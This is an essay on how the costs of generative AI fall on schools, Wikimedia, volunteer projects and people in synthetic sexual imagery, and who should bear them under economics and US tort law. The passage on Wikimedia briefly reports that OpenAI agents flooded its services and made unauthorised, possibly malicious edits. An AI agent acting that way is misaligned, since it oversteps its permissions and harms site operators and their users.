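# Who pays for the costs that generative AI imposes on schools, platforms and bystanders

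## Externalities and the ways a loss can be shifted

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, can do much of the coursework that schools and universities set, so they rewrite assessments and investigate suspected cheating. Hotlines, online platforms and volunteer-run projects sort through reports and submissions that the software produces faster than people can read them. Some people who have never used it are depicted in synthetic sexual imagery, meaning sexual images or video of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent.

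The people who bear these costs did not sell the software, and most had no say in its release. In *AI's Tax on Society*, the privacy scholar Solove (2026) lists student misuse, floods of submissions to journals and deepfakes among the costs that AI companies push onto everyone else. He wants the companies to bear them, so that market prices reflect which uses of AI are worth having. His essay gives no figures, but it rests on an argument about prices that economists have examined for a century. That argument applies to some, but not all, of the losses people blame on AI.

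### Losses inside and outside the price

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone outside the transaction and that the price does not reflect. The economist Pigou did not use the word in *The Economics of Welfare*, but he described cases where one person sells a service to another and incidentally harms third parties who have no practical way to enforce compensation. His examples included factory smoke, which cost a town money in laundry, damaged buildings and extra artificial light, and alcohol, whose sale he thought should carry the cost of the additional police and prisons it made necessary. Alcohol is the closer parallel to generative AI because the customer does the damage and the seller only makes it possible. When someone pays for an image tool and uses it to make a sexual picture of a classmate, her loss is an externality because the price covers computing,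 wages and profit but includes nothing for her.

A pecuniary externality is a loss that reaches others only through changed prices or demand. For example, an illustrator may lose commissions because publishers can now get cover art more cheaply from an image generator. Economists accept that such a loss hurts, but they do not ordinarily treat it as a reason for correction. *Notes on Externalities*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of an auction in which Smith tops Jones's $450 bid for a chair by bidding $500. Jones is worse off because he must now offer $501, but the seller receives whatever extra the buyer pays.

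Pigou had already argued more fully that a new technology takes over a piece of work only when its total cost is below what the old producer would have to spend just to keep producing. The buyer's saving is therefore at least as large as the margin the old producer gives up, so a full accounting must include the publisher's saving as well as the illustrator's loss. Pigou concluded that governments should not make railways compensate canals, or hold back electric lighting to protect a town's gasworks. His reasoning compares total gains and losses, but the publisher's saving does not go to the illustrator. It also does not answer the separate complaint that a developer (the company that trains a generative model) copied the illustrator's work without paying for it. That complaint is about an input to the model, and it would remain even if the illustrator had never lost a customer.

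*A Tale of Two Externalities*, from a pro-market website, describes a pecuniary externality as one that lowers someone's earnings without reducing their ability to produce, as when self-checkout machines reduce the demand for cashiers. When lecturers spend their afternoons in misconduct hearings, the university's loss is not just pecuniary, because it has less time for teaching. The same is true of a volunteer project whose reviewers are busy with machine-written submissions.

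A single electricity bill can contain both a pecuniary loss, which economists would leave alone, and a loss that they would correct. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts both displaced creative work and higher utility bills near data centres among AI's externalities. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. To the extent that bills rise because data centres compete for the same electricity, the households' loss is pecuniary. But the paper also describes cases in which a utility prepares for demand that never arrives and then, with its regulator's approval, recovers the money from other customers. Those households pay for capacity that somebody else asked for. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years,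 whether or not they use it.

### Charging, bargaining and preventing

The injured party is outside the contract, so no change in the terms between buyer and seller will help. Pigou's remedy was for the state to tax the activity. Economists now call this a corrective levy, a charge equal to the harm an activity causes, so that the payer takes the harm into account. Suppose a use of some product is worth *b* to the firm after its own expenses and does *h* of harm to strangers. The firm goes ahead whenever *b* is above zero, but society gains only when *b* is greater than *h*. With a charge of *h*, the firm goes ahead only when society gains. Britain had a rough version in Pigou's day, when it charged motorists a petrol duty and a licence tax and spent the proceeds on the roads their cars wore out.

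In an invented example, each use of an image tool brings 10 cents of benefit, all of it to the firm, and 15 cents of expected harm to strangers. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so 15 cents could mean that one use in 100,000 does $15,000 of damage. A safeguard would cost 4 cents a use and cut the expected harm to 3 cents.

If the firm doesn't have to pay for the harm, it skips the safeguard, because it makes 10 cents a use without it and 6 cents with it. Each use then causes 15 cents of harm, so society loses 5 cents. If the firm has to pay for the actual harm, it loses 5 cents a use without the safeguard but makes 3 cents with it, after subtracting 4 cents for the safeguard and 3 cents for the remaining harm. It installs the safeguard, and society gains 3 cents a use. Under a ban, society would neither gain nor lose, which is better than allowing the tool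 without the safeguard but worse than allowing it with the safeguard.

The charge has to vary with the harm, which a flat fee per use does not. Under a flat fee of 15 cents a use, the firm would lose 5 cents without the safeguard and 9 cents with it, so it would withdraw the tool and society would forgo the 3-cent gain. Under a flat fee of 3 cents, the firm would keep 7 cents without the safeguard and 3 cents with it, so it would skip the safeguard. Society would then lose 5 cents a use, even though the state collects the full amount of harm that a careful firm would have done. Faivre and Cen warn more generally that a government that taxes a poor proxy for the harm will discourage too little or too much.

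In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that restraining A from harming B also harms A, so the question is which harm is more serious. He thought economists had overlooked this by asking only how to restrain A. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, and protecting the doctor from the noise meant making fewer sweets.

He then argued that bargaining could settle such questions without a tax. In his best-known example, a rancher's third steer destroys an additional $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way the steer costs him $3, and he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more. Similarly, the image tool's safeguard would save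 strangers 12 cents a use, so they could pay the firm 5 cents to install it, and both sides would gain even if the firm were not liable.

Medema (2020) restates the theorem that grew out of this argument as two separate claims. The first is that if people are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources end up in an efficient use whoever holds the legal right at the start. The second, stronger claim is that they end up in the *same* use whoever holds the right. This requires further conditions, roughly that what people would pay or accept does not depend on how rich they are. That fails for a schoolgirl with no money, who could not offer much to keep her face out of a picture however much she cared.

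Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. Parties must find each other, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A bystander, someone harmed by a model's output though she neither used nor bought the model, has trouble with the first step, because neither she nor the firm knows that she will appear in a picture before the model generates it. Schools face a different obstacle. Parties need a settled right to bargain over, and a university has no clear legal entitlement to coursework free of machine-written prose. Where many people are harmed, as with smoke, Coase accepted that government regulation might do better than the market, but he added that doing nothing would often be cheaper than either.

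Bargaining is therefore of little practical use to most of the people who bear AI's costs. Coase's insistence on considering the costs to both sides is more useful. For example, evidence is needed to determine whether a university could change an examination for less than a developer would spend on making its model refuse coursework.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on that comparison in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He took it as "axiomatic" that accident law exists mainly to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them (quoted in Posner 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). For the image tool, that sum is 15 cents without the safeguard and 7 cents with it (4 for the safeguard and 3 for the remaining harm). A 20-cent safeguard that prevented all the harm would still be a mistake, because it would cost more than the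 15 cents of harm it prevented. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the sum as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm if one happens. Spending on care should rise until one more cent would save less than a cent of expected harm.

This leads to the idea that the law should place a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, though identifying that party is harder than defining it. Shavell points out that the idea assumes either side could prevent the accident alone by taking one definite step. Often both sides can reduce the risk somewhat, and then the best result requires some care from each. Cheating seems to be such a case, since supervised exams prevent some of it and developers' restrictions might prevent some more.

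### Prevention, compensation and fairness

A rule about who pays can serve three aims. It can prevent harm, so far as prevention is worth its cost. It can compensate the people who suffered the loss. And it can be fair, by charging someone who ought to pay, such as the person who did wrong.

Calabresi's sum concerns prevention. Posner goes further and argues that leaving a victim uncompensated is not in itself a cost, because compensation only transfers money, and the only real cost is that of running the insurance. This is correct as accounting, but it means that total costs don't show whether victims are compensated, so anyone who cares about compensation has to measure it separately.

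The image tool shows how far the aims can diverge. The table applies the same invented figures, in cents per use, to a case where courts and tax offices work perfectly and for free. In the table, negligence means liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, and strict liability means liability for harm that someone causes even if they took reasonable care.

| Arrangement | Safeguard | Firm | Strangers | State | Society |
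|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | No | +10 | −15 | 0 | −5 |
| Taxpayers compensate strangers in full | No | +10 | 0 | −15 | −5 |
| Negligence | Yes | +6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Strict liability | Yes | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Corrective levy, kept by the state | Yes | +3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |

Under negligence, a court would expect the firm to install the safeguard, since 4 cents of care avoids 12 cents of harm. A firm that does so owes nothing for the remaining 3 cents of harm, so the strangers bear it. Strict liability makes the firm pay those 3 cents to the strangers, and the levy makes it pay the treasury instead. All three prevent the same amount of harm, but only strict liability compensates the strangers. Taxpayer compensation also makes the strangers whole, but it doesn't prevent any harm.

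Even the equality among those three depends on the figures. If the benefit of each use is 6 cents instead of 10, a careful firm under a negligence rule still makes 2 cents a use (6 − 4) and carries on, though society loses 1 cent (6 − 4 − 3). Under strict liability, the firm would lose that cent itself and stop. Shavell derives the general result that a negligence rule can induce the right amount of care and still permit too much of the activity.

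Compensation can also give victims less reason to prevent harm. In Shavell's model, victims who know they will be fully compensated take no care unless the law denies compensation to those who were careless. A university that could bill a developer for every misconduct hearing would have less reason to redesign its examinations. Shavell notes that both sides behave as they should if injurers pay the state for the harm and victims bear their own losses, but this leaves victims uncompensated.

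Minimising costs conflicts more sharply with fairness. If the cheapest way to prevent synthetic sexual imagery were for girls to keep every photograph of themselves off the internet, a rule that only minimised costs would leave the loss with the girls, and hardly anyone would call that just. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main alternative to the economic view, corrective justice, which holds that people have a duty to repair the wrongful losses their conduct causes. On this view, a tax cannot replace damages even when the sums are equal, because a taxpayer has not had to answer for a wrong. Compensation and fairness can also diverge. New Zealand replaced lawsuits over accidents with a scheme that pays from a common pool, so an injured person can get money without anyone having to establish who was to blame. This suits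 victims who need the money better than it suits those who want the wrongdoer to pay it.

### Diffuse costs and the default rule

Much of the cost that generative AI imposes on others is diffuse, meaning it is spread over so many people or institutions that each share is small, hard to trace or not worth suing over. A volunteer who loses an evening to a machine-written bug report would pay more for a lawyer's first letter than the evening was worth. Such losses are also hard to trace. A student who hands in a suspicious essay may have used any of several chatbots, or had help from a friend. Universities also held misconduct hearings before chatbots existed, so only some of the staff hours are due to AI, and only some of those to any one company. Faivre and Cen contrast electricity, which meters record, with the harm to creative workers, which is scattered over many people and hard to measure.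 A lawsuit also takes time and adds legal fees and the expense of running the courts.

The law also makes it harder to shift a loss. Courts in negligence cases seldom compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or property. Public nuisance lets governments sue over interference with a right common to the public, but its use to get around this limit is disputed.

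Each claimant who gives up is acting sensibly, but together they leave the firm with little to pay. Suppose that in the invented example, successful claims cover only a share *q* of the harm. The firm then expects to pay 15*q* cents a use without the safeguard and 4 + 3*q* cents with it, so it installs the safeguard only if *q* is more than one third. If claimants recover a quarter of the harm, the firm prevents none of it, because settling the few claims that arrive is cheaper. Synthetic sexual imagery differs in that the loss to the person depicted can be large enough to justify a lawsuit, but she still has to find the person who made the picture, or a company that the law will hold responsible for it.

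When no remedy works, the loss stays with whoever suffered it, and common-law judges have long regarded that as normal. Holmes (1881) wrote in *Lecture III* of *The Common Law* that "loss from accident must lie where it falls." He argued that there is no point in penalising action as such, because people have to act and the public generally profits from their activity. The state could insure everyone against misfortune, but he thought its machinery was "cumbrous and expensive" and that those who want to set it going should show some clear benefit. He also thought it unjust to make a person pay merely because his act caused the harm, when a prudent man would not have foreseen it.

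That last condition also allows an exception to the rule, since Holmes accepted liability for harm that a prudent person would have foreseen. His examples were runaway horses and a man who raises a stick in self-defence and strikes somebody behind him. A company whose image tool has millions of users may be able to predict that there will be victims, and roughly how many, even if it cannot name one, so its plea of accident is weaker than that of the man with the stick. Holmes's worry about expensive machinery still applies, and for small, scattered losses it is probably the better objection.

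Anyone who wants to shift the costs of generative AI has to justify doing so, and there are five competing views on whether a good justification exists and who should pay. Under the first, the costs would stay with schools, platforms and the public, on the ground that they can adapt for less than it would cost a court or agency to shift the loss. Under the second, AI companies would pay damages for the harm their products do, which would give them a motive to prevent it. Under the third, the whole industry would pay a levy, so that nobody would have to trace each loss to one company. Under the fourth, insurers would pay for losses out of premiums and could charge more where the risk is greater. Under the fifth, taxpayers would pay, so that people who have been hurt, and institutions that serve everyone, get help without waiting for someone to establish fault.

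## The case for leaving the costs with those who adapt

A general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, changes the work of many institutions that had no part in making it. Universities revise their courses as computing changes the jobs their graduates take, and they do not charge computer makers for the work. People who would leave the costs of generative AI where they fall see no reason to treat it differently. They accept that schools, platforms and volunteer projects have spent time and money dealing with it, but deny that this gives anyone a claim against the companies that built it.

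In *The Cost Implications of AI in Postsecondary Education*, Alex Usher, a Canadian higher education consultant, argues that universities should respond to AI by changing how they assess students. He grants that AI is "a complete disaster" for anyone who thinks that only unsupervised essays and assignments can show what a student knows, but universities can also use oral examinations, supervised written tests and disputation, the formal debate by which early universities examined their students. He does not discuss whether AI companies should contribute, and it would take several further steps to conclude from his argument that they should not.

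### Obsolescence, benefits and charges

The take-home essay worked as a test because writing one took hours of a student's own labour. It also took little time to mark. Usher roughly estimates that a professor could mark in 10 minutes what had taken a student 10 hours. Universities neither created the conditions that made this possible nor bought a right to them, so when those conditions ended, they lost a convenience that nobody owed them. Pigou took the same position when he denied that railways should compensate canals. On this view, much of what schools count as damage is obsolescence rather than injury.

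The parallel with canals is imperfect because it depends on the customers gaining at least as much as the canal loses. A student who has a chatbot write an essay saves time, but Usher thinks the student also misses the thinking that was the point of the exercise, and the university then has to spend more to find out what the student knows. Together, these effects could easily be a net loss. Obsolescence also doesn't describe what happens to a woman in a fake sexual picture, since nothing she owned or did has gone out of date.

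The institutions that bear costs also use the technology, so a fair account would subtract their gains. Usher mentions chatbots that imitate ancient Chinese philosophers, and simulations of encounters between settlers and indigenous peoples that students can explore on their own. He doesn't estimate what these are worth, and he points out that a university that adds them still spends more than before, even though AI has made them cheaper to produce. They improve teaching but don't provide money for supervised exams.

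Subtracting benefits from costs in this way matters for compensation but not for prevention. Suppose, with invented figures, that student misuse costs a university $3 million a year, and that the university gains $4 million a year from its own use of AI, after paying for it. The university is $1 million a year better off with AI, so its claim to compensation is weak. Now suppose a developer could spend $500,000 on a safeguard that reduced the cost of misuse by $2 million without affecting the university's own use. That safeguard is worth having whether or not the university is better off overall. Subtracting benefits is harder still to defend when the gains and losses go to different people, since a tutoring program that helps one pupil does nothing for a classmate whose face is in a fake sexual picture.

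Charging developers for other people's adaptation would also make useful products more expensive. If calculator makers had had to pay for rewriting mathematics exams, they could not have reduced the bill by designing a better calculator, because any calculator that worked would have made some of the old questions pointless. They could only have sold fewer calculators or raised the price, for engineers and shopkeepers as well as students, and the exams would still have needed rewriting. Much of the cost to universities is like this, because the ability that lets a model write an undergraduate essay also lets it write a business letter. The argument is much weaker where a developer can block a harmful use and keep the others, for instance by preventing a photo editor from making sexual pictures of real people.

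Technologists make a related case about crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, Noble (2026) points out that journalists and researchers depend on crawlers, the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old versions of websites, and shoppers benefit from them when comparing prices. Noble accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline, and that some owners cannot afford to upgrade, but still regards locking down websites as a threat to the open internet.

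Finally, the people affected often know best how to adjust. A law school and a history department may need different replacements for the essay, and their own staff can choose better than a court or a tax office could. But Usher's account suggests that the main obstacle is time rather than knowledge, since nearly all of his alternatives take more of professors' time. He expects humanities departments to cope, because they have fewer and fewer students per teacher, but business schools already have very many students per teacher and would find it harder. One of his suggestions, working out which questions AI has difficulty answering, has also become much less useful, since the leading models can now answer most of what an examiner could ask an undergraduate in writing.

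### Calculators and web search

Usher cites calculators as evidence that universities can adapt. When calculators arrived, there were calls to ban them, but mathematical subjects found ways round the problem. The precedent is good evidence that adaptation is possible, but weaker evidence of how difficult it will be. An examiner who allows calculators can still test whether students know which calculation to do. Students who give an essay question to a chatbot can have it do the reasoning as well as the writing, so allowing chatbots may leave the examiner with little to test.

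For websites, web search is the closer precedent. Search engines have long sent crawlers through other people's sites at the owners' expense, and many owners welcomed them because the search results sent readers back. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes this exchange for Wikipedia and its sister sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the servers, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google. No court or agency had to work out compensation, because the site owners who bore the expense also gained the readers.

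AI has weakened that exchange. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that a University of Washington paper found that the AI summaries in Google's search results reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Taken alone, the loss of readers is pecuniary. The Wikimedia Foundation also wants its content to spread, and it estimates that some 5 billion people use Wikipedia content somewhere, while 1.5 billion read it on Wikimedia's own sites each month. But Wikipedia finds its donors and editors among its readers, so with each lost visit it gets less in return for serving crawlers.

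### The bargain over Wikipedia's servers

Even if the law doesn't shift a cost, the party that bears it can try to negotiate with the party that caused it. Private bargaining is the remedy that best fits this view because it requires neither a lawsuit nor a tax. Coase explained why bargaining often fails, and most of those who bear AI's costs cannot attempt it, though Wikimedia did and partly succeeded.

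Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other media from Wikimedia rose by 50%. Mueller and colleagues at the Wikimedia Foundation attribute the rise largely to programs collecting images for AI models. Crawlers also cost more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to readers, so it can serve popular pages from there. Requests for obscure pages have to travel to a core data centre, which uses more resources. Crawlers make more of these requests because they work through everything, while people tend to read the same pages. Bots therefore accounted for at least 65% of the most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. On those figures, a bot's page view produces roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

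The extra load from crawlers matters most when many people visit at once. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. The Foundation builds its systems to absorb such surges, but by then crawlers were taking up part of the spare capacity.

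Some bots are not run by AI companies. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a New York Times article, attributes nearly a third of the most intensive bandwidth demands to scrapers that take content without paying. Those scrapers are only a subset of all bots, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

The Foundation sells an alternative to scraping through a commercial subsidiary, Wikimedia Enterprise. Its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (15 January 2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller companies. Customers can request the latest version of any article, download a copy of Wikipedia updated every hour, or receive changes as editors make them. They also get contractual guarantees of service.

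They do not pay for the articles themselves, which anyone may copy under a free licence. Occasional use of the service is also free, according to heise online's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots*, while the price of intensive use seems to be negotiated.

Wikimedia Enterprise was already profitable before that announcement. In the financial year 2024–25, it took in $8.3 million and spent $4.4 million. It had 13 commercial customers at the end of the year, though some were on trial or contributed in kind. Since January 2022 it has made a total profit of $646,000, after repaying the Foundation's early investment.

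These accounts do not show whether the companies cover the costs they impose. Enterprise spends the $4.4 million on its own service, and its report gives no figure for how much crawlers add to the cost of running the public servers. Enterprise reports that long-term contracts have helped reduce that burden, but not by how much.

Many crawlers kept scraping without a contract. In spring 2026 the Foundation began limiting how fast scrapers could take data, but it could stop only about 30% of abusive requests, according to the New York Times article. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists two of the Foundation's goals for the following year: to move more commercial bots to Enterprise, and to halve the time its reliability engineers spend fighting scrapers.

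A contract for data also does little about accidents. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, visited millions of Wikimedia pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), Wikimedia thinks this traffic may have caused a partial outage of the query service for its database, Wikidata. The agents also made unauthorised edits, some of them possibly malicious. Wikimedia Enterprise has not named OpenAI as a partner, although its customers can remain anonymous.

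### Whether paid access encloses a commons

In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) worry that such deals come close to enclosure, in which landowners fenced off shared land for private gain. Volunteers built Wikipedia as a common resource that no single party could control. If a few AI companies come to pay for its upkeep, they could influence its priorities by threatening to stop paying.

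However, Khattar and Kostakis regard payment for heavy commercial use as the least that reciprocity requires, since otherwise small donors subsidise the training of private models. In their view, payment becomes enclosure when the terms are opaque, power is concentrated and the community has no meaningful oversight.

The Wikimedia Foundation does better at limiting its dependence on revenue from Enterprise than at being open about its deals. Enterprise brought in 4% of the Foundation's revenue in 2024–25, and the Foundation caps its share at 30%. But the parties have not disclosed the financial terms of their deals, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. The Foundation's trustees receive advance notice of the largest contracts, while Enterprise's report describes no such role for volunteers.

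A Wikipedia contributor who writes as HaeB raised a more practical objection in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues. Wikimedia's principles include a "right to fork", which lets anyone copy a whole project and run it elsewhere if they lose confidence in the Foundation. For more than a decade, the Foundation had offered no bulk download of the media files on Wikimedia Commons, its image library. In April 2025 it asked automated users to keep media downloads below 25 megabits a second. At that speed, copying the 144 million files would take almost a year and a half even if they averaged only one megabyte each. A limit aimed at AI companies therefore also restrains volunteers who might want to move the project elsewhere.

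Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that is already available in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Publishing the missing download would therefore not remove the load, though it would do much to protect the right to fork. She added that the Foundation would make exceptions for some users who need higher limits.

Volunteers have also borne some of the burden of enforcement. In March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced limits on automated requests across all its programming interfaces (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add support for new global API limits*, 2026). Datta objected on the technical mailing list Wikitech-l (2026) that the limits would slow down the tools contributors use for moderation.

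### What made the deal possible

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers and has a clear right to decide how heavily others may use them. It does not own the articles, so it sells fast, reliable access to them, and it can throttle users who do not pay. It could also measure the load. While moving some systems, its engineers noticed that only a fraction of the expensive requests behaved like those from a web browser. According to Dataconomy, the Foundation did not threaten to sue when it urged AI companies to use the paid service. It could rely on its control of the servers instead.

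That control works best against companies that identify themselves. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot, and that some crawlers get round the limits. According to MediaWiki, the project's technical site, others send requests through household internet connections to look like human readers. A company willing to do this has less reason to pay, so the deals probably attract firms that care about their reputation or need a steady supply of fresh data.

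Smaller sites also control their own servers, but they have less to offer AI companies, which can do without almost any one of them. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source projects that struggle with aggressive crawlers and cannot practically sue. Volunteers who maintain a program such as curl, a tool for transferring data, cannot easily bill the strangers who send them machine-written bug reports.

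A single university is in an even weaker position. It has no settled right to bargain over, and it cannot reliably measure AI use because, as Usher says, there is no dependable way to detect it. It also cannot throttle a chatbot that a student uses at home. It may have some influence as a customer if it buys AI services for its staff and students, but if it wins restrictions from one company, students can switch to another company's product. Universities could bargain together, as buyers of other goods sometimes do. Usher is sceptical that they would. He thinks Canadian universities would gain from building AI teaching tools jointly but expects them not to.

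A person who appears in synthetic sexual imagery gets no warning, and her photographs may already be online, so she cannot withhold them as Wikimedia can withhold fast access. If she finds out afterwards, she could pay the maker to delete the picture, but that would reward him for making it. Paying her in advance would be no better, since she may not be willing to sell permission at any price.

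## The case for making AI companies liable

A woman depicted in a fake sexual picture had no chance to negotiate with the company whose tool made it. If she can claim damages, the company has a reason to consider such harm in advance. People who favour liability would extend that reasoning to schools, platforms and others who bear the costs of generative AI.

Supporters of liability argue that a company that earns money from a model should pay for the damage the model does, as it pays for computing and wages. They add that only the company can decide what the model will refuse and how closely to watch for misuse. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, applied this argument to cyberattacks when he sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that businesses, governments and the public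 should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

Liability also does not require a new agency. Judges applied old rules about carelessness and nuisance to railways, cars and lead paint, and they could apply them to AI. Laura Edelson, who studies social media at Northeastern University, doubts that the United States will ever ban social media, Education Week reported. But she thinks the states are "finally finding a way to rein this in" by suing over product design.

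### Four routes to a remedy

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, varies by US state, but most states allow four routes to liability in some form.

| Route | What a claimant must usually prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a loss of a kind the law compensates |
| Product liability | A product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and the defect injured a person or damaged other property |
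| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and that harm occurred |
| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right common to the public and was a substantial cause of the interference |

A school that sues an AI developer for negligence to recover the cost of staff time spent investigating AI-written coursework would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken. It could point to a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written, or to a record of outputs that teachers could search. The school might instead sue a deployer, the company or person that puts a model into a product or service others use. A deployer that advertised undetectable essays to students could hardly claim that it did not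 foresee cheating.

Even so, the school would probably lose before a court considered any precaution, because developers generally owe no duty of care to prevent purely financial loss. Most exceptions to that rule involve a closer relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor who was slow to renovate its premises, partly because the work was meant to benefit that particular restaurant. A student's private chatbot account creates no such link between the developer and the school.

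Product liability concerns the thing sold, and courts have often hesitated to call software a product, though some now do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a boy who died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot he had talked to at length. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

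A school would still struggle to win. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed, and it is hard to describe a model that can write good business letters but not good undergraduate essays. It is much easier to describe an image tool that refuses to undress real people, which helps those suing over pictures made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The school would also have to show that the defect injured someone or damaged property, but its only loss is the money it paid its staff.

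Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that they should treat training and releasing advanced AI the same way, because reasonable care cannot remove the risk of catastrophe. That might help the victims of a disaster, but it would not help the school, since a misconduct hearing does nobody physical harm.

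Public nuisance offers the best prospect because it protects shared interests as well as bodies and property. A state or city can sue on the public's behalf, while a private claimant must usually show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law should not extend to making and selling lawful products. But in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), California's Court of Appeal largely upheld an order that paint companies pay into a fund to remove lead paint from homes.

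### Why staff time is hard to recover

The rule against compensating pure economic loss can defeat a claim even when the defendant was plainly careless. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not sue in negligence for the lost income, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Judges fear that financial losses spread without a natural limit. Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

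Lawyers and economists therefore count different losses. An economist would count the afternoon the lecturer spent in a misconduct hearing but not the illustrator's lost commissions, while a court would usually compensate neither.

Public bodies face a further obstacle in many US states, where a government cannot charge a wrongdoer for the ordinary public services it provides. Lawyers call this the free public services doctrine. When Flagstaff, Arizona, sued a railway for its emergency costs after a derailment, a federal appeals court ruled against the city in 1983, holding that the cost of such services "is to be borne by the public as a whole" unless a legislature decides otherwise. State schools already employ teachers to set work, mark it and deal with cheating, so a developer would argue that extra hearings are more of the same service.

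The public services rule has exceptions. A legislature can authorise recovery, and some courts distinguish a single accident from persistent misconduct. In 2002 Ohio's Supreme Court let Cincinnati pursue gun makers partly on that ground. The burden of AI-written coursework is also persistent, but a school would still have to show that the developer did something wrong. The public services rule doesn't apply to private universities, but the economic loss rule does.

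### Whether Section 230 protects generated output

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person libelled on a forum can therefore sue the author of the post but not the forum. Whether the law also protects an AI company depends on who provided the chatbot's answer. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

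Those who argue that Section 230 does not protect AI companies rely on that definition. They argue that a chatbot composes sentences no third party wrote, so the company behind it is at least partly responsible for creating them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, though the Court decided that case without interpreting the section.

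Opponents of liability point out that a model does nothing until a user types a request, and that it draws its material from text other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from web pages, and have held that a service does not become a co-author by offering neutral tools. Opponents see a chatbot as a more elaborate version of these services. They add that without immunity, only the largest companies could afford the lawsuits.

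The argument for protecting AI companies from liability is strongest when a chatbot accurately repeats what a web page says. It is weak when the model invents an accusation, and weaker still when a tool makes a fake sexual picture, because the picture did not exist before. The user supplied the photograph and the request, but the words "in part" mean that the company can also count as a creator.

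Claimants can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a suit over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. A school could likewise argue that it objects to what the product does, not to anything the company published, but it would still face the problem of economic loss.

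### *New Mexico v. Meta*

The closest precedent is New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The state sued in December 2023, and the case went through two trials in 2026. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) covers both trials.

In the earlier trial, a jury considered whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading young people about the risks of its platforms. The jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of those risks. In March they found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Because this was a civil penalty, the state did not have to prove what the deception had cost anyone.

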